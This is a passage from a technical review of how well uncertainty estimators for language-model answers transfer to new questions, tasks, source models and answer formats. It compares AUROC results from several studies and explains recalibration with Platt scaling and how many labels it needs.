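where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of such vectors in the training set. The other two trained estimators, HUQ-MD and HUQ-RMD, average the percentile rank of a distance with that of the average log-probability.

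The three distance-based estimators were among the worst. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and source model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated responses may not look unusual, because the same model wrote them all. But an AUROC of 0.27 is well below guessing, so responses with unusual hidden states were more often free of hallucinations. Length may also explain this. Averaging over more tokens should bring a long response's vector closer to the mean, and long responses contained more hallucinations. The two HUQ estimators had the same average AUROC, to two decimals, as the plain average log-probability on all four tasks, so adding the distance seems to have made almost no difference.

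The poor results for these five estimators are weak evidence about LARS, APRICOT or P(IK), which learn from correct and incorrect answers. The source models are also old and weak, and got only 7% to 14% of the scored answers right on PreciseWikiQA. Agnimo and colleagues chose these models because RAGTruth has human labels for their responses.

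## How estimators perform on new questions, source models and answer formats

Most of the scores so far come from tests that use the same kind of question and the same source model as the training data. At least four things can change when an estimator is in use, and each can make a different part of what it learned no longer apply.

| What changes | Example | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
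| The questions, but not their kind | TriviaQA to another set of factual questions | Knowledge of which topics the source model gets wrong |
| The task | Factual questions to arithmetic | Knowledge of what a right answer usually looks like |
| The source model | Llama to Qwen | The usual range of token probabilities, or the meaning of a direction in the hidden states |
| The answer format | A name to a paragraph | Averages over the whole answer |

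An estimator trained only on questions about people would learn which token probabilities to trust for names. Yaldiz and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B gives dates higher probabilities than names, even though its dates are not correct more often, so the estimator would accept too many wrong dates from this model.

### New questions and new tasks

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 feature sets under matched training. The seven datasets cover short factual questions (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC). For each dataset and feature set, they trained a linear probe on about 800 labelled answers, then tested it on about 200 more from the same dataset and on the other datasets.

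The table gives AUROC for some of the features. The first column of scores averages over five source models, while the other two are for Qwen3 8B alone, so small differences between columns mean little. The lookback ratio measures how much of the source model's attention goes to the prompt rather than to the answer it has written so far.

| Features | Same dataset | Other dataset, same kind | Other kind of question |
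|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, estimators that used hidden states and attention were hard to beat. They also did well on other datasets of the same kind, but lost more than half of their advantage over guessing on a new kind of question. A probe trained on yes-or-no questions might learn that the source model answers "yes" too readily, which wouldn't help it judge an answer like "Canberra". The lookback ratio may have failed because prompts differ so much between datasets. For example, BoolQ prompts include a passage, while TriviaQA prompts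 don't.

Internal Variance was the exception. It compresses each answer into three numbers, the first of which measures how much the direction of the hidden state varies between layers. With h(l) for the hidden state at layer l, averaged over the answer's tokens, it is

1 − ‖ average over l of h(l)/‖h(l)‖ ‖

The probe takes three numbers as input. The first is 0 if every layer's vector points the same way, and 0.29 if there are two layers whose vectors are at right angles. The second is based on the covariance between layers and is low when the layers nearly repeat one another. The third is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. With only three inputs, the probe has little capacity to memorise a topic or format.

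Srey and colleagues also count the ten highest token probabilities among the features that transfer well. Their score dropped slightly less than that of averaged hidden states but still ended lower, at 0.588 compared with 0.640, so compression alone doesn't guarantee good transfer. Two of Internal Variance's three numbers come from the group's own earlier work. Its lead needs confirmation, because the transfer results come from single runs and the order of the features changed substantially with Gemma 3 12B as the source model.

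Entropy alone did worse than guessing on new datasets. A linear probe on a single number learns little except whether a higher number means a right answer is more or less likely. If it learns this backwards, an AUROC of 0.6 becomes 0.4. Srey and colleagues saw this with the two layer-based numbers, where probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders.

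An untrained score avoids this problem because its direction is fixed. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared the average log-probability of an answer with classifiers trained on 1,000 labelled MMLU-Pro questions per source model. Both were tested on other MMLU-Pro questions and on TriviaQA. The table gives AUROC.

| Source model | MMLU-Pro: log-probability | MMLU-Pro: classifier | TriviaQA: log-probability | TriviaQA: classifier |
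|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

The trained baseline exceeds the untrained score by 0.012 for Llama on MMLU-Pro, contrary to the abstract's claim that it never does. This difference is well within the margin of error. On TriviaQA, the classifiers were barely better than guessing.

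The choice of baselines limits the conclusion. Both are logistic regressions on an embedding of the question, and one also uses the question's similarity to entries in a knowledge base. Neither uses the answer or its token probabilities, so the result applies to estimators that learn only which questions are hard. LARS, which uses both the answer and its token probabilities, still beat the fixed formulas on a new set of factual questions but had almost no advantage on arithmetic.

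Log-probability also brought only modest gains when used to choose which questions to send to a stronger model. When Nguyen sent the 40% of MMLU-Pro questions with the lowest scores, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 55.8%. The stronger model alone scored 78.7%, so sending a random 40% would have given 0.6 × 35.8 + 0.4 × 78.7 = 53.0%. Selecting questions by score therefore added less than three percentage points.

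If hidden states work best on data like the training data and token probabilities transfer better to new data, it makes sense to combine them. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, tried this with two older source models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained a random forest on the 4,096 numbers in one hidden state, with and without a few added "data-agnostic" features. For short answers, they used four features, the average and maximum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities and entropies. For multiple choice, they used five, the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. The AUROC values below are for Llama 2 7B.

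| Trained on | Tested on | Hidden state | Hidden state and added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.534 | 0.514 |
| SWAG | MMLU | 0.547 | 0.522 |

A forest trained on TriviaQA itself scored 0.796, so the added features in the first row recovered nearly all of the AUROC lost in transfer. Across both source models, these features raised AUROC in 32 of 36 transfer tests. The other four tests all involved Llama 2 and SWAG, a set of questions about how an everyday scene continues, and in all four the estimator using only the hidden state performed close to chance.

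Ha and Vo traced the failures to the weight the forest gave the added features. For Llama 2 on SWAG, some hidden-state numbers influenced its predictions more than any of the added features. The forest learns from the training dataset, where numbers specific to that dataset may well be the best predictors, so training doesn't specifically favor features that would transfer. Keeping only the 300 hidden-state numbers most correlated with correctness gave the added features more influence, but didn't consistently increase the benefit of adding them.

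Ranking improved, but calibration error (ECE) rose in 30 of the 36 tests. Ha and Vo marked the short answers with ROUGE-L, whose bias may have inflated some of the gains. Their main results also don't include a forest trained on the added features alone, so they don't rule out that token probabilities might have transferred just as well without the hidden state.

### A new source model

Changing the source model often hurts an estimator less than changing the task. Nguyen's classifier for Qwen scored between 0.663 and 0.675 on Llama and Mistral, about the same as the classifiers trained for those models. The same kind of classifier failed on TriviaQA, so what it learned about difficulty applied to other models but not to other questions. LARS and the Generalized Correctness Models of Xiao and colleagues also transferred well between source models, but HALT and LOS-Net, which receive probabilities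 without words, did not.

Hidden states seem harder to transfer between models, because a direction in one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's. One solution is to run the finished text through the probe's own model, even if a different model wrote it. Srey and colleagues did this with factual claims written by Qwen3 8B. An Internal Variance probe on the smaller Qwen3 4B scored 0.687, while one on Qwen3 8B itself scored 0.681. On claims written by Gemma 3 12B, the Qwen3 4B probe scored 0.629 and a probe on Gemma itself scored 0.591.

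The choice of outside model and feature still matters. Gemma's Internal Variance probe scored only 0.643 on Qwen3 8B's claims, and its lookback-ratio probe scored 0.441, worse than guessing. But these results give little reason to think a probe needs the source model's own activations to judge a claim.

### Longer answers and free text

The claims in that experiment came from a test of whether probes trained on short answers work on longer texts. Srey and colleagues had three source models write up to 512 tokens about each of 500 subjects, including people, books and cities. One language model split the texts into single claims, and another, GPT-5.4 mini, marked each claim right or wrong. The "benchmark" probes in the table were trained on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets. The "biography" probes were trained on 256 marked claims from one set of biographies. AUROC is averaged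 over eight other sets of texts.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, untrained | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Benchmark probe, Internal Variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Benchmark probe, last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Biography probe, Internal Variance | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
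| Biography probe, last hidden state | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that benchmark training preserves a useful signal, and they recommend such probes as a starting point when the new texts have no labels. This is fair for Internal Variance, which roughly matched semantic entropy without needing extra samples. But average entropy, one of its three inputs, did at least as well on its own for all three source models, without any training. The 7,000 labels therefore seem not to have improved the ranking of claims beyond what entropy alone achieved.

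The averages also hide large differences between subjects. For Qwen3 8B, the Internal Variance probe scored 0.778 on claims about films and 0.593 on claims about events. GPT-5.4 mini marked these eight sets without reference text, so some of its marks may repeat common misconceptions.

Answer format affects how well probes perform even when training and test data match. Srey and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after long reasoning. The probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning. Long reasoning recovered some of the loss, and on mathematics problems it made Gemma's answers more accurate and easier to judge.

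*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) tested a bigger change, from code to ordinary text. GPT-4o wrote programs, and stronger models repaired those that failed their tests, changing as little as possible. Any token that the repair changed counted as wrong. This method labeled tokens, lines and whole programs without human annotators.

The estimator was a probe on Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B, a model far smaller than GPT-4o. Qwen, with its weights fixed, computed a hidden state for every token in a program, and the probe reduced each state to 32 numbers. To score a line, the probe took the maximum of each of the 32 numbers across the line's tokens and passed these maxima to a logistic regression. The same procedure works for a whole program or answer.

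The probe's AUROC for lines was 0.76 when it was trained on all four code datasets. It fell to between 0.55 and 0.67 when Gros and Devanbu left the test dataset out of the training data. Some of this difference may come from pooling the datasets in the first test. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one dataset and 24% in another, so a probe could score well on the pooled test partly by recognising which dataset a program came from.

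They then tested the probe on 1,200 examples from HaluBench, which contains correct and hallucinated answers in ordinary language. It scored 0.72 but was overconfident. That score is surprisingly good for a probe trained only on code, but they report no simple baseline for it. Response length alone did nearly as well on one dataset in Agnimo and colleagues' tests, so length may explain some of the 0.72. Transfer was also worse when the probe used later layers instead of the middle one.

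### What a few hundred new labels can repair

The HaluBench probe needed recalibration, which is the cheapest repair after a change of task. Platt scaling replaces each confidence c with

c′ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

where logit(c) = log(c/(1 − c)) and σ is the inverse function, which turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. One fits a and b to labelled answers from the new task. Using the logit has the advantage, as *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out, that a score which is already calibrated can pass through unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0.

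Suppose that on a new task an estimator's answers with confidence 0.9 are right 60% of the time, and those with confidence 0.8 are right 40% of the time. Setting a = 1 and b = −1.79 turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.4, which removes the calibration error. But if "Sydney" had 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.8, the wrong answer would still come first. Any positive a keeps the order, and so the AUROC. (A negative a reverses the order, which helps only if the estimator ranks answers backwards on the new task.)

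*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports Platt scaling for seven models, fitted separately in each of three scientific domains. It changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.003, which is consistent with the algebra. The formula can change the ranking only if it uses information beyond the confidence itself. *CaliPPer* (2026), a method for binding prediction rather than language models, lets a and b depend on an input's distance from known data. For a language model, fitting separate values for arithmetic and trivia could move every arithmetic answer below the trivia answers, but the order within arithmetic would stay the same.

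Recalibration can also give a nearly useless score an excellent ECE. If the confidences contain little information about the new task, the best value of a is close to 0, and every answer gets a confidence close to the overall share of right answers. Gros and Devanbu saw this with GPT-4o's token probabilities for lines of code. Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.29 to 0.01, but the AUROC was only 0.61. The Brier skill score, which is the percentage reduction in Brier score compared with always giving the overall share, was 3%. The HaluBench probe had a Brier skill score of 7% after recalibration. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures for this reason.

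The labels should come from the new task. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a repair fitted to labelled questions from GSM8K and unlabelled questions from the harder MATH dataset, then tested on MATH. For a Llama model, the error was 0.247 without the repair, 0.235 with 500 GSM8K labels and 0.249 with 1,000. Fifty labels from the new task would be enough to estimate the share of right answers with a standard error of about 0.07, and 250 would reduce that to about 0.03.

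If the ranking has failed, the labels are better used to train a new probe. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for useful performance within a dataset, and that more labels brought only modest gains. On Qwen3 8B's biographies, a linear probe on the last hidden state scored 0.648 with 64 labelled claims, 0.724 with 128 and 0.782 with 256. On the eight other sets of texts, going from 64 to 256 labels raised the probe's average score only from 0.581 to 0.620.

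Larger probes didn't improve performance on the other texts. With 128 labels, a probe with a hidden layer of 32 units scored 0.737 on the biographies, slightly above the linear probe, but 0.572 on the other texts, below the linear probe's 0.608. The extra capacity probably let it fit details of the biographies.

Label quality also matters. On 100 SciQ answers, ROUGE-L matched a human annotator's labels 55% of the time, while a language-model judge matched them 94% of the time. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. The judge's labels were apparently also used to score the probes, which favours those trained on them, but the judge's close agreement with the annotator suggests that the advantage is real.

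On the biographies, a new hidden-state probe trained on 256 good labels did not always beat the benchmark-trained Internal Variance probe. It scored higher for Qwen3 8B (0.782 to 0.673) and Gemma 3 12B (0.741 to 0.710), but lower for Llama 3.1 8B (0.661 to 0.775). It is therefore worth holding back some of the labels to compare the new probe with the old one and with plain entropy.
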